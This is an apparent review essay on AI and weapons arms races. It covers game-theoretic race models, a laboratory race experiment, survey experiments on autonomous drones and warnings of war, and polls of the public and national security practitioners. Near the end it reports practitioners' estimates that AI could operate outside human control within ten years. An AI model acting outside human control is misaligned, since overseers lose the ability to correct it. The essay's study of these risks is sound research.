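*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a technology and each can see how much the other knows. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits may reach the highest level of knowledge, at which the technology is completely safe and certain to work, but its rival may win or cause a disaster in the meantime.

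A close race can be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is high and the laggard's crude AI system has a reasonable chance of success, the laggard will risk using it, because it has little other hope of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better, and the danger falls. But if enmity is moderate or the crude system rarely works, the laggard waits. If it then catches up, the race becomes more dangerous, because both sides have a system worth using.

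News that a state is behind can therefore make it give up, wait or gamble, depending on how far behind it is and how much it fears defeat. Roussel and colleagues found a similar pattern in their contest for superintelligence. For some combinations of risk and capability, the front-runner pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause has given it a chance. They call this outcome "Subversion". A leader that displays its superiority to discourage a rival may instead prompt that rival to race.

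Stafford and colleagues also found that sharing safety methods, which some writers recommend even between opponents, can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, states hold back from the most powerful version of the technology when each use carries a disaster risk above about 20%. Below about 17%, everyone uses it at every stage. Cutting the risk of each use from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. The same could happen with autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2022 that major powers had held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remained.

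This problem is less severe between bitter enemies, who may already be using their most dangerous versions and will use them more safely if they share safety methods. Sharing may therefore do more good between enemies than between milder rivals, although enemies are less likely to agree to it. In this model and the two before it, reducing enmity never increases the danger, whatever the size of the gap.

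### What the states are assumed to know about the danger

All these models assume that states know exactly how dangerous the technology is, something real governments argue about. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that chooses a safety level of 0.7 knows that it faces a 30% chance of disaster, so no warning could change its estimate of the risk. A real warning might show that a given amount of testing improves safety less than officials had thought. They might respond by testing more, or they might decide that testing achieves too little to be worthwhile, and the model cannot be used to predict which.

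Evidence about how bad a disaster would be matters in the model because enmity (η) measures how bad defeat is relative to disaster. At an η of 0.9, a government considers losing the race safely nearly as bad as disaster. If arguments about human extinction persuade both governments that disaster would be ten times as bad as defeat, η falls to 0.1. With μ at 1, unlimited decisiveness and full knowledge of each other's capabilities, the risk then drops from 63% to about 10%. A warning about existential risk that both governments believe can therefore reduce the risk as much as a political reconciliation. But it has no effect on two states that know they are exactly level in a race where luck plays no part, because they abandon all safety at any level of enmity above zero.

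Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops the assumption that the danger is known. In his model, each competitor decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends on the competitor with the loosest restraints, so anyone more careful loses ground without making the world safer. In equilibrium, all competitors therefore choose equally loose restraints, and the one that values victory most determines how loose those restraints can be.

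Polborn's model predicts no extra restraint if evidence of danger persuades a cautious government but not the most reckless one. Evidence that persuades the most reckless government may help, but the effect is limited by how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly more powerful technology improves the odds of winning. Suppose two competitors each value victory at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. If the odds of winning are proportional to the power of each side's technology, they stop loosening restraints roughly where loosening them a further 1% would cut everyone's chance of survival by 0.024%. If the race is 20 times as decisive, they tolerate a cut of up to 0.48%. In a sufficiently decisive race, they remove every restraint, however little they value victory.

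### Who bears the risk, and how many are racing

Emery-Xu and colleagues first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This suits a technology that one state completes and uses while the other gives up, but a laboratory about to lose can also have an accident. They therefore also model a case in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. With unlimited decisiveness, η at 0.9, μ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, giving the loser's safety equal weight raises the risk of disaster from 44% to 69%.

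They also assume that a disaster hurts both states equally, which fits extinction better than it fits a faulty targeting program. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which only the state that deploys the technology suffers, and their main results held because the fear of losing still pushes each side to cut corners. States may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies mind less, and find that a democracy facing a careless autocracy would lower its safety in response. This mechanism is plausible but does not depend on the type of government.

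The models give different results for more than two competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams raise the risk whenever all capabilities are public, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. With μ at 3 and η at 0.9, the risk is 51% with five teams and 27% with two. Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. With more competitors, one that slightly loosens its restraints is less likely to change who wins, so it has less to gain from doing so.

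In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. An extra competitor can add a close rival, reduce everyone's chance of winning, or divide a limited supply of talent and computing power. The effect on safety depends on which of these matters most. All three may matter at once for the United States and China, which each have several leading developers.

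Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. These firms could accept every warning about AGI and still race, so more evidence of danger would not be enough to stop them. In some circumstances, the model supports remedies that change the firms' incentives through mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or the entry of a cautious public developer.

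### How states find out

In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, knowledge of a rival's capability is either complete or absent, but in practice it usually comes late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, when they deploy their systems. It also describes 2026 work by Fudenberg and Koh on how the speed of monitoring affects a race between two firms. Delay matters most in close races. If each side sees only what the other could do months ago, a state that appears comfortably ahead may already have lost its lead, so a cautious government will assume that its rival is closer than it looks.

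States also choose what to reveal, and they sometimes lie. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this out of their model but illustrate it with the missile gap, in which Soviet boasts led Americans to believe they were behind and to build faster. They treat Sputnik, the first satellite, as the reverse case, a public demonstration that started a close race. The cases show that the model can describe real events, but they are weak tests of it because the researchers chose them knowing how they ended, and other causes, such as domestic politics, could also explain them. Unlike true disclosure, a bluff can frighten a rival that would have relaxed if it had known the facts.

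Finally, the states in these models cannot make agreements. Each looks at its rival's strength and decides alone how careful to be. If they could agree on minimum precautions, they would also need to know about each other's conduct, such as how much testing the other side does. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can then make both sides better off, because each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. A government could therefore have good reason to let inspectors see how it tests a system while keeping the system's performance secret.

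## Experiments on people told of dangers or of rivals

Game theory predicts how a state that calculates correctly would respond to a warning or to news of a rival's progress. But people may misjudge probabilities, copy a rival without calculating, or reject a weapon on principle. Researchers have studied these reactions by paying people to race each other in a simplified game and by running survey experiments.

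### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each played a company competing with the other's to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and how far each had got. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

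The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned a few points in each round, more for unsafe development than for safe. Only players who won or tied risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% risk of losing everything.

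The rules imply the following expected points for a player in a nine-round race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player takes one unsafe step and the rival always plays safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, players who both stay safe do much better than players who both race. But one unsafe step breaks a tie, and even with a maximum risk of 90%, it adds only a 10% risk over nine rounds. Each player therefore has a strong reason to get slightly ahead, and the other then has a reason to catch up. The game resembles a race of unlimited decisiveness between two equal states, in which even the smallest cut in safety is enough to win.

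From the second round on, people chose unsafe development about 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task did not choose unsafe development more often.

In a third group, with a maximum risk of only 10%, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and its mix of people was different. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allowed for paired players influencing each other. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence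 that people responded to the level of danger.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, those who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if their opponent had just played unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. The preregistered statistical model gave a smaller coefficient, 0.282, which would turn 50% into 57% and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. That model accounts for differences between pairs in their general tendency to play unsafe, so some of the stronger association may come from pairs that settled into risky play early, rather than from people responding to each other's latest move.

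The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing unsafe, which fits the claim. But after a player's own unsafe move, each step of lead was associated with roughly 20% higher odds. That increase could be noise, although the difference between the two situations is statistically significant. Position in the race is also hard to separate from habit, because players who take more unsafe steps tend to end up ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han call these analyses exploratory because they turned to them after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against treating the associations as causal.

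They also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn most. With a maximum risk of 90%, the most successful strategy was to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. At the two lower risk levels, starting unsafe earned more. The simulation matched the real players best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it may explain their choices but doesn't show that they reasoned this way.

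In this game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, as a faulty targeting program mainly hurts the force that rushed to field it. Experimenters could make the danger shared by letting one player's accident wipe out both players' earnings. People might then take more care to avoid harming someone else, or less care because their own restraint would no longer keep them safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts less care when the danger is shared.

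Every group had a rival, so the experiment could not measure how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Some people may gamble when the stake is £2, even without a rival. The players also received no warning that changed their beliefs. Each knew one maximum risk from the start, whereas an official typically learns after the race has begun that a technology is more dangerous than expected.

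### Warnings of catastrophic war

Survey experiments come closer to that situation because they give people new information. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published through that research organisation in 2019. All 2,000 American respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in it. A control group read nothing more, and the other three groups each read a short news article.

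One article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. Another warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

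Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, and only on the first statement. Zhang and Dafoe report that agreement fell by 27%, while GovAI wrote in its summary of the survey that the warning "slightly decreases" support for military investment. The percentage probably refers to an average agreement score, not to the share of people who changed their minds. If so, the two descriptions are easier to reconcile, since people agreed only weakly with the statement to begin with and a 27% fall from a low score is small.

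The Hawking article warned of the same war and had no detectable effect, so the danger alone cannot explain the result. Readers may have found Musk more persuasive, or the appeal to common humanity may have distracted them from the warning. The result may also be due to chance, because with three articles and two statements the researchers had six opportunities to find a difference.

The nationalist article may have failed because it told people little that was new. Even the control group had just read about an arms race with China. The Musk article still reduced support for military investment, even though its readers already had a rival in mind. A warning can evidently matter to people who are thinking about an arms race, at least for a few minutes and among members of the public.

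But it did not make people noticeably more supportive of cooperation. Many respondents saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. Agreement with the two statements was almost uncorrelated across the whole sample (−0.05). Even among those who read the Musk article, the correlation was only −0.12, according to GovAI's appendix. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that warnings about an arms race need to explain the trade-off, for example by arguing that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

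### Information about mistaken targets

People responded much more strongly to information about which of two weapons makes fewer mistakes. For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations mission against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would choose the target, or an autonomous drone, whose software would choose it. Everyone read that civilians might die by mistake. Some groups also read figures, presented as data from earlier operations, on how often each kind of drone mistook civilians for insurgents.

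Without such figures, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When people read that both drones made equally many mistakes, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled, which implies support of roughly 13%. When they read that the remote-controlled drone made slightly more mistakes, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies about 60%. A much larger advantage for the autonomous drone implies about 65%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Most people who were willing to switch did so once the autonomous drone was even slightly safer.

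A separate sample of 300 people, who read the scenario without figures, estimated on average a 55% risk of hitting the wrong target for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. The equal-risk text therefore made autonomous weapons look better than most readers expected. The experiment was a strong test of reassurance but included no text in which the autonomous drone was more dangerous. Such a warning could have moved few people toward the human pilot anyway, since 93% of the control group already preferred that option.

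People who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to choose the remote-controlled one, so fear of accidents was not the only reason for this preference. About a third would apparently have refused the autonomous drone even when it was much safer. To test other explanations, Rosendorf and colleagues told one group that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not increase support for the autonomous drone. Most people in another sample thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for an autonomous drone's mistakes, yet those who thought so were no less likely to support its use. A follow-up survey produced limited evidence that people who worried more about human dignity were more opposed to using the autonomous drone.

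*Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) offers a possible explanation for why some people switch and others don't. Horowitz and Maxey argue that people's attitudes to a new weapon depend both on whether they hold a moral conviction about it and on whether they care about its results or object to the weapon itself. Evidence that an autonomous drone kills fewer civilians could persuade someone whose moral objection is to civilian deaths, but it would not answer someone who thinks that no machine should decide to kill. In two waves of a large American election survey, they found that moral concerns persisted but varied in strength from person to person.

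Accident risk is an argument for caution only while the technology makes more mistakes than the alternative. If a later version makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot, people who opposed it because of accident reports have a reason to support it.

In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China to find out whether the pattern was limited to Americans thinking about terrorists. They varied the risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information, and the kind of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

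News about rivals could still have an effect, despite the result for the enemy's identity. The scenario presented an aggressive state as the target of an attack, but did not tell respondents that it was developing its own autonomous weapons, which is the information that matters in an arms race.

### News that others are building the weapons

Research on that kind of information grew out of a legal dispute. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, applies the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate the clause because so many people oppose them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had found that about 55% of Americans opposed them.

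Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, tested in 2016 whether that opposition depended on context. He told some respondents that autonomous weapons would protect American troops, and varied whether the weapons were more effective than the alternatives. Both considerations affected opinion, and support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, according to *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016) from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Horowitz has also claimed that people's moral qualms disappear once adversaries are developing and deploying the weapons, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in a student newspaper, The Colgate Maroon-News.

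Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios were biased in favour of the weapons. He had told people about the benefits but had not asked them to imagine a weapon that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She also pointed out that half of the respondents remained opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that the scenarios were not uniformly favourable, since some respondents had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than others. He had left out a scenario in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed autonomous weapons. He thought it was a harder test to see whether that opposition would survive favourable information. He strongly suspected that unfavourable information would increase opposition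 and suggested that someone test this.

They also disagreed about what such surveys measure. Horowitz argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons and form their opinions from what politicians, officials and campaigners tell them, so an experiment that shows people different messages resembles a real debate. Carpenter replied in a comment on his post that she did not object to survey experiments in general, but that people who have just read about military necessity, and nothing about humanitarian harm, are not consulting their consciences.

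Her objection is a good reason not to use his results to judge whether a weapon offends the public conscience. It matters less for learning how information changes opinion, because the researcher then has to vary the information. But the choice of messages still limits which changes a study can detect. Horowitz's experiment, like the one in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, could show how opposition to autonomous weapons weakens but not how much a warning would increase it.

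A general sense of urgency may be enough to make people more supportive of autonomous weapons. *Adopting AI* (2023) found average support of 2.03 when it asked about them in general and 2.31 when it asked about a situation of high importance for American national security. The second question did not mention a rival's weapons. Because the two averages come from different questions, the comparison is looser than one between random groups that answer the same question, with only some given extra information.

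*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) tested how news about other countries affected support for developing lethal autonomous weapons among 2,500 Americans. Support rose among those who read that rivals were already developing them, and among those who read the same about allies. In non-experimental data, Americans who perceived more competition from other countries were also more likely to support the weapons, as were those who were more militaristic, supported American dominance or viewed AI favourably. A 2025 Gallup poll, described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), also found that Americans' views changed when the question mentioned another country's weapons.

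*AI on the Battlefield?* attributes the increase to concern for security, which can override opposition to a taboo weapon. This explanation fits news about rivals well but news about allies less well, because allies' weapons pose little threat. People may infer from an ally's decision that the weapon works, that a respectable government can use it, or that its spread is inevitable. If so, the news could speed up adoption even among people who do not fear an attack, and reducing hostility between rivals would only partly counteract this effect.

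Information about competition did not change respondents' support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People may reasonably want their country to build a weapon and also want every country to give it up. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state has reason to race but would still gain from an agreement that bound both sides. The same is true in an assurance game if the state expects its rival to race. Politicians therefore cannot assume that voters who want to match China's weapons would reject a treaty.

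True information about a rival could also make people less eager to race. In another part of Zhang and Dafoe's survey, respondents were randomly assigned to compare either American or Chinese AI research with that of other industrialised countries. About 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52% rated Chinese research that highly. GovAI's report noted that the United States had more AI companies and supplied more of the papers at a leading conference, and it recommended experiments that give people accurate information about both countries' abilities. For someone who thinks China is ahead, an accurate report of an American lead would make the threat seem smaller, whereas the news in *AI on the Battlefield?* would make it seem larger. The size of the lead would probably matter too, based on Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

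### Why the effects are hard to compare

The researchers asked different questions, so ranking these messages by their effects can't show that accident data matter more than warnings of war. Rosendorf and colleagues asked which of two drones a commander should use in a strike already under consideration. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and *AI on the Battlefield?* asked about developing autonomous weapons. Someone could prefer the more accurate drone for a particular strike and still oppose buying more such drones.

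The messages also differed in how directly they bore on the question. A figure on mistaken targets gives a reader who cares about civilians nearly everything needed to choose between two drones. After reading a quotation about catastrophic war, the reader must still judge how likely the war is and how much American investment would add to the risk. Such a warning also leaves unclear whether China would hold back if the United States did, which matters a great deal when both countries would suffer the disaster.

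But precise numbers did not always help. Players in the laboratory race knew their risk exactly, yet behaved alike whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. In the drone experiment, widening the gap in error rates also changed little once the autonomous drone was the safer choice. People in both experiments may have asked whether the risk was acceptable, or which option was safer, and paid little attention to the size of the difference. A testing agency that refines its estimate of a failure rate may therefore change fewer minds than one that shows for the first time that a new system is better or worse than the old one.

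The claims in all the survey texts also went unchallenged. Respondents read what a rival was building, or how many mistakes a drone made, and answered within minutes. An official would hear the same claim from people with budgets or contracts at stake, and might spend weeks listening to others dispute it. The experiments measure how people respond to a claim they accept for the purpose of a survey, which may be a poor guide to how many would believe it in a real debate or still act on it a month later.

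Officials also know more than the public, and they answer for the results. A minister may take the blame for a defeat after delaying a weapon, or for an accident after approving it. Public opinion can make either choice politically easier, but it rarely determines how long a targeting system spends in testing.

### Testing danger and rivalry together

Officials usually hear about danger and rivals at the same time. Zhang and Dafoe put their warning and their nationalist message into separate articles, so no respondent read both. *Mind over Metal* varied accident risk and the enemy's identity, but not the enemy's weapons programme. An experiment could test the two kinds of information together by assigning people to read a warning, news of a rival's progress, both or neither.

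Suppose, with invented numbers, that the groups differed as follows in how many people wanted to field a weapon sooner.

| | No news of a rival | News that a rival is building the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50% | 65% |
| Warning of danger | 35% | 60% |

If the warning lowered support by 15 percentage points among people who had read nothing about a rival but by only 5 points among those who had, news of the rival would have removed two-thirds of the warning's effect. If the warning instead lowered support by 15 points in both groups, the effects of the two kinds of information would add up, and a government could assess each separately.

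Such an experiment needs many people because it compares two differences, each of them uncertain. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires roughly 390 people in each. The same chance of detecting that a warning's effect is 10 points smaller in one column than in the other requires about 780 people in each of the four groups, or some 3,100 in all. With a sample of 2,000, like Zhang and Dafoe's, the chance would be only about 60%.

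A larger experiment could test the theory more closely. Some people would read that the rival was racing, and others that inspectors had confirmed it was holding back. Some warnings would describe an accident that harmed only the country using the weapon, and others a disaster that harmed both countries. If people reason as the simple models assume, a grave enough warning about their own side's accidents should lead them to favour delay whatever the rival is doing. A warning of shared disaster should have much more effect on those told that the rival was holding back. If it had the same effect on those told that the rival was racing, they would be responding to something the models leave out, such as a moral refusal to contribute to a catastrophe.

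Researchers could run a version of this with military officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at once. Each participant can usually judge several scenarios, which helps when researchers cannot recruit thousands of people. An officer may trust a system and still want another year of trials, so a crossed experiment could ask officers how many months of testing they would require before fielding a weapon, and compare the answers of those who had read about its failures, about a rival's version, or about both.

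## What the public and national security practitioners say in surveys

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries early in the year. Among people with otherwise similar views, those who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Before the survey, the researchers had predicted that people who saw more risk would be less supportive.

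The survey covered 1,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

| Use of AI | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
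| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.52 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

The autonomous weapon was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. These averages exclude people who felt unable to judge. More than a quarter of French respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with about 7% in China. People who objected to autonomous weapons on principle were more likely to give no answer, so the averages may make the public look a little more accepting than it is.

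Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived risk by asking how far people agreed that AI would destroy jobs, take control of people's lives, help parties manipulate voters and, if unchecked, threaten humanity's existence. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.45 for the perceived benefits of AI and 0.17 for hawkishness, or willingness to use military force. The expected difference in support between two otherwise similar people at opposite ends of a scale is therefore 0.6 points for risk, 2.7 for benefits and 1.0 for hawkishness.

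This comparison is between otherwise similar people, but people who see more risk in AI may also see less benefit. If each extra point of perceived risk came with about 0.22 points less perceived benefit, the two associations would cancel out, and worried people as a group would be no more supportive of military AI than anyone else. The result is still odd, especially for the autonomous weapon. The association with perceived risk was larger for that use, at 0.15, even though someone who fears losing control to AI should object most to a machine that kills without human intervention.

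### Why worried people might support military AI

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may want military AI because they think AI is dangerous. If the technology is that powerful and rivals are building it, their own country may seem to need it too. A state reasons the same way when it joins a race because it expects its rival to race anyway. If this reasoning explains the result, warnings about AI could increase public support for adopting military AI.

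Other survey answers give this reading only limited support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were slightly more supportive of military AI, which would make sense if they saw it as protection. But trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan. People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were also more supportive, although people who want AI weapons because they see the world as lawless should have less of that confidence. The questions about risk also fit the explanation poorly, because fear of unemployment or voter manipulation gives people little reason to want software that picks targets for air strikes.

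They also raise a second possibility, that the questions partly measured how important people think AI is. Someone who follows AI closely may expect it to do both great good and great harm, while someone who pays it little attention may give middling answers to everything. Familiarity with AI does not necessarily bring trust. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68% of Americans called themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, while trust in it remained low.

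The association could also come from the way people answer surveys. Some tend to agree with any statement or choose high numbers, so they would score high on the risks of AI, on its benefits and on support for military AI, regardless of their views on war. This habit would also explain why confidence in the international order had an unexpected positive association of the same size, 0.10. There are signs of it in Taiwan, where the average answer was 5.31 to the statement that Taiwan should do everything it can to prevent attacks by expansionist states, including using military force, and 5.48 to the statement that using military force is never justified. Some respondents may have taken the second statement to mean aggression, but many must have agreed with both.

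The polling company removed 1,388 people who rushed or gave the same answer to every question in a block. This removed the worst cases, but not people with a mild tendency to agree. That tendency can't explain everything, because higher numbers also meant more trust on the question about major powers, and trust had almost no association with support.

All three explanations predict the correlation, so distinguishing between them requires further tests. If people support military AI out of necessity, the correlation should be strongest among those who believe that rivals are building it. If attention to AI is the cause, the correlation should shrink among people with similar knowledge of the subject. If the cause is a habit of agreeing with survey statements, the correlation should weaken or reverse when the statements about risk are worded so that agreement means seeing less danger.

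The survey gave respondents no new information, so it doesn't show how a warning would affect their views. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment gave participants articles with new information, and the only article with a clear effect lowered support for military investment.

### Support for the same weapons if others build them

Mentioning a rival has a larger and more consistent effect on survey answers. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to consider other nations developing these weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. According to Axios, strong support rose by 13 percentage points, to 25%. The Axios headline named China, but Gallup's account refers only to other nations.

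Brookings, a think tank, found nearly the same change in an older survey of internet users. Support for developing AI for warfare was 30%, but 45% if adversaries were already doing so. Opposition fell from 39% to 25%, while the share who did not know barely changed, from 32% to 30%. On balance, the extra support therefore came from people who had opposed the idea rather than those who did not know.

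Gallup does not say that it randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so its comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on news about rivals, though those had similar results. The second question also assumes that the other country has already gone ahead. Respondents can choose only whether to build the weapons, with no option to seek an agreement first.

In the same poll, 87% of respondents already thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The second question may therefore have shifted opinion more by reminding people of rivals than by giving them new information. If a reminder is enough to move 14% of the public, officials can gain support for purchases by presenting each one as an answer to China, even without new intelligence about China.

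Yet Gallup reported that 80% of Americans in the same survey wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, while only 9% put speed first. If the whole sample answered both questions, at least a third of Americans favoured both keeping these rules and building autonomous weapons once others had.

That combination is consistent because the questions describe different choices. A question about safety and data security probably makes people think of companies, chatbots and their personal information, and the stated drawback is delay. The weapons question is about military force, and the drawback of refusing is that another country has weapons the United States lacks. A person can want careful testing of commercial AI and still not want American soldiers to face weapons they cannot match. To learn whether people would accept a military disadvantage for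 safety, a pollster would have to ask, for example, whether the Pentagon should test an autonomous weapon for another year if that meant China would field one first.

### How wording changes the answers

Small differences in wording can make the public look cautious or eager on the same subject. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) describes a February poll of 1,976 adults by a technology policy think tank. When the options separated research from use, 49% wanted to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21% favoured deployment. ITIF also reports that 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against adversaries, even if it never deployed them.

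The 71% is almost the sum of the other two figures, so the answers to both questions may reflect the same opinions. A defence secretary could truthfully say that seven in ten Americans want to develop AI-controlled weapons, and a campaigner that only two in ten want to field them.

Surveys also tend to find more support for a principle than opposition to a specific breach of it. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a March poll of 2,200 adults for an advocacy group, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Asked next whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% said no and 29% said yes. The gap is wider in the nine-country survey. Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but they gave a slightly favourable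 4.31 to a "defense system" that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The word "defense" may have raised the second rating, as may the question's mention of enemy units rather than people.

Answers like these give governments a good deal of freedom to speed up or delay a weapon. A politician can argue for fielding it sooner by describing it as a defensive system that rivals already have, or for delaying it by asking whether a machine should decide who dies.

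### What practitioners think of the danger

National security practitioners know more about military AI systems than the public does and have more influence over them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Respondents included retired generals, diplomats, intelligence officials and former White House staff, along with some academics and technical experts.

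The researchers found respondents through professional networks and personal recommendations. They invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey, 85% of whom worked on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their job. People who already considered AI important were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which supported and partnered on the survey, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The think tank says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Still, the percentages may not hold for the wider national security community.

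The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Some of this disagreement may be about what the phrase means, since it could cover anything from one program that ignores its instructions to an AI that nobody can ever stop. While 87% of respondents put the chance of losing control at 10% or more, only 26% saw a chance that high of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many evidently expect a loss of control to do limited harm or be reversible.

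Respondents also said how much risk of such a catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About a third (35%) set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the risk and the limit. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above the level they thought acceptable.

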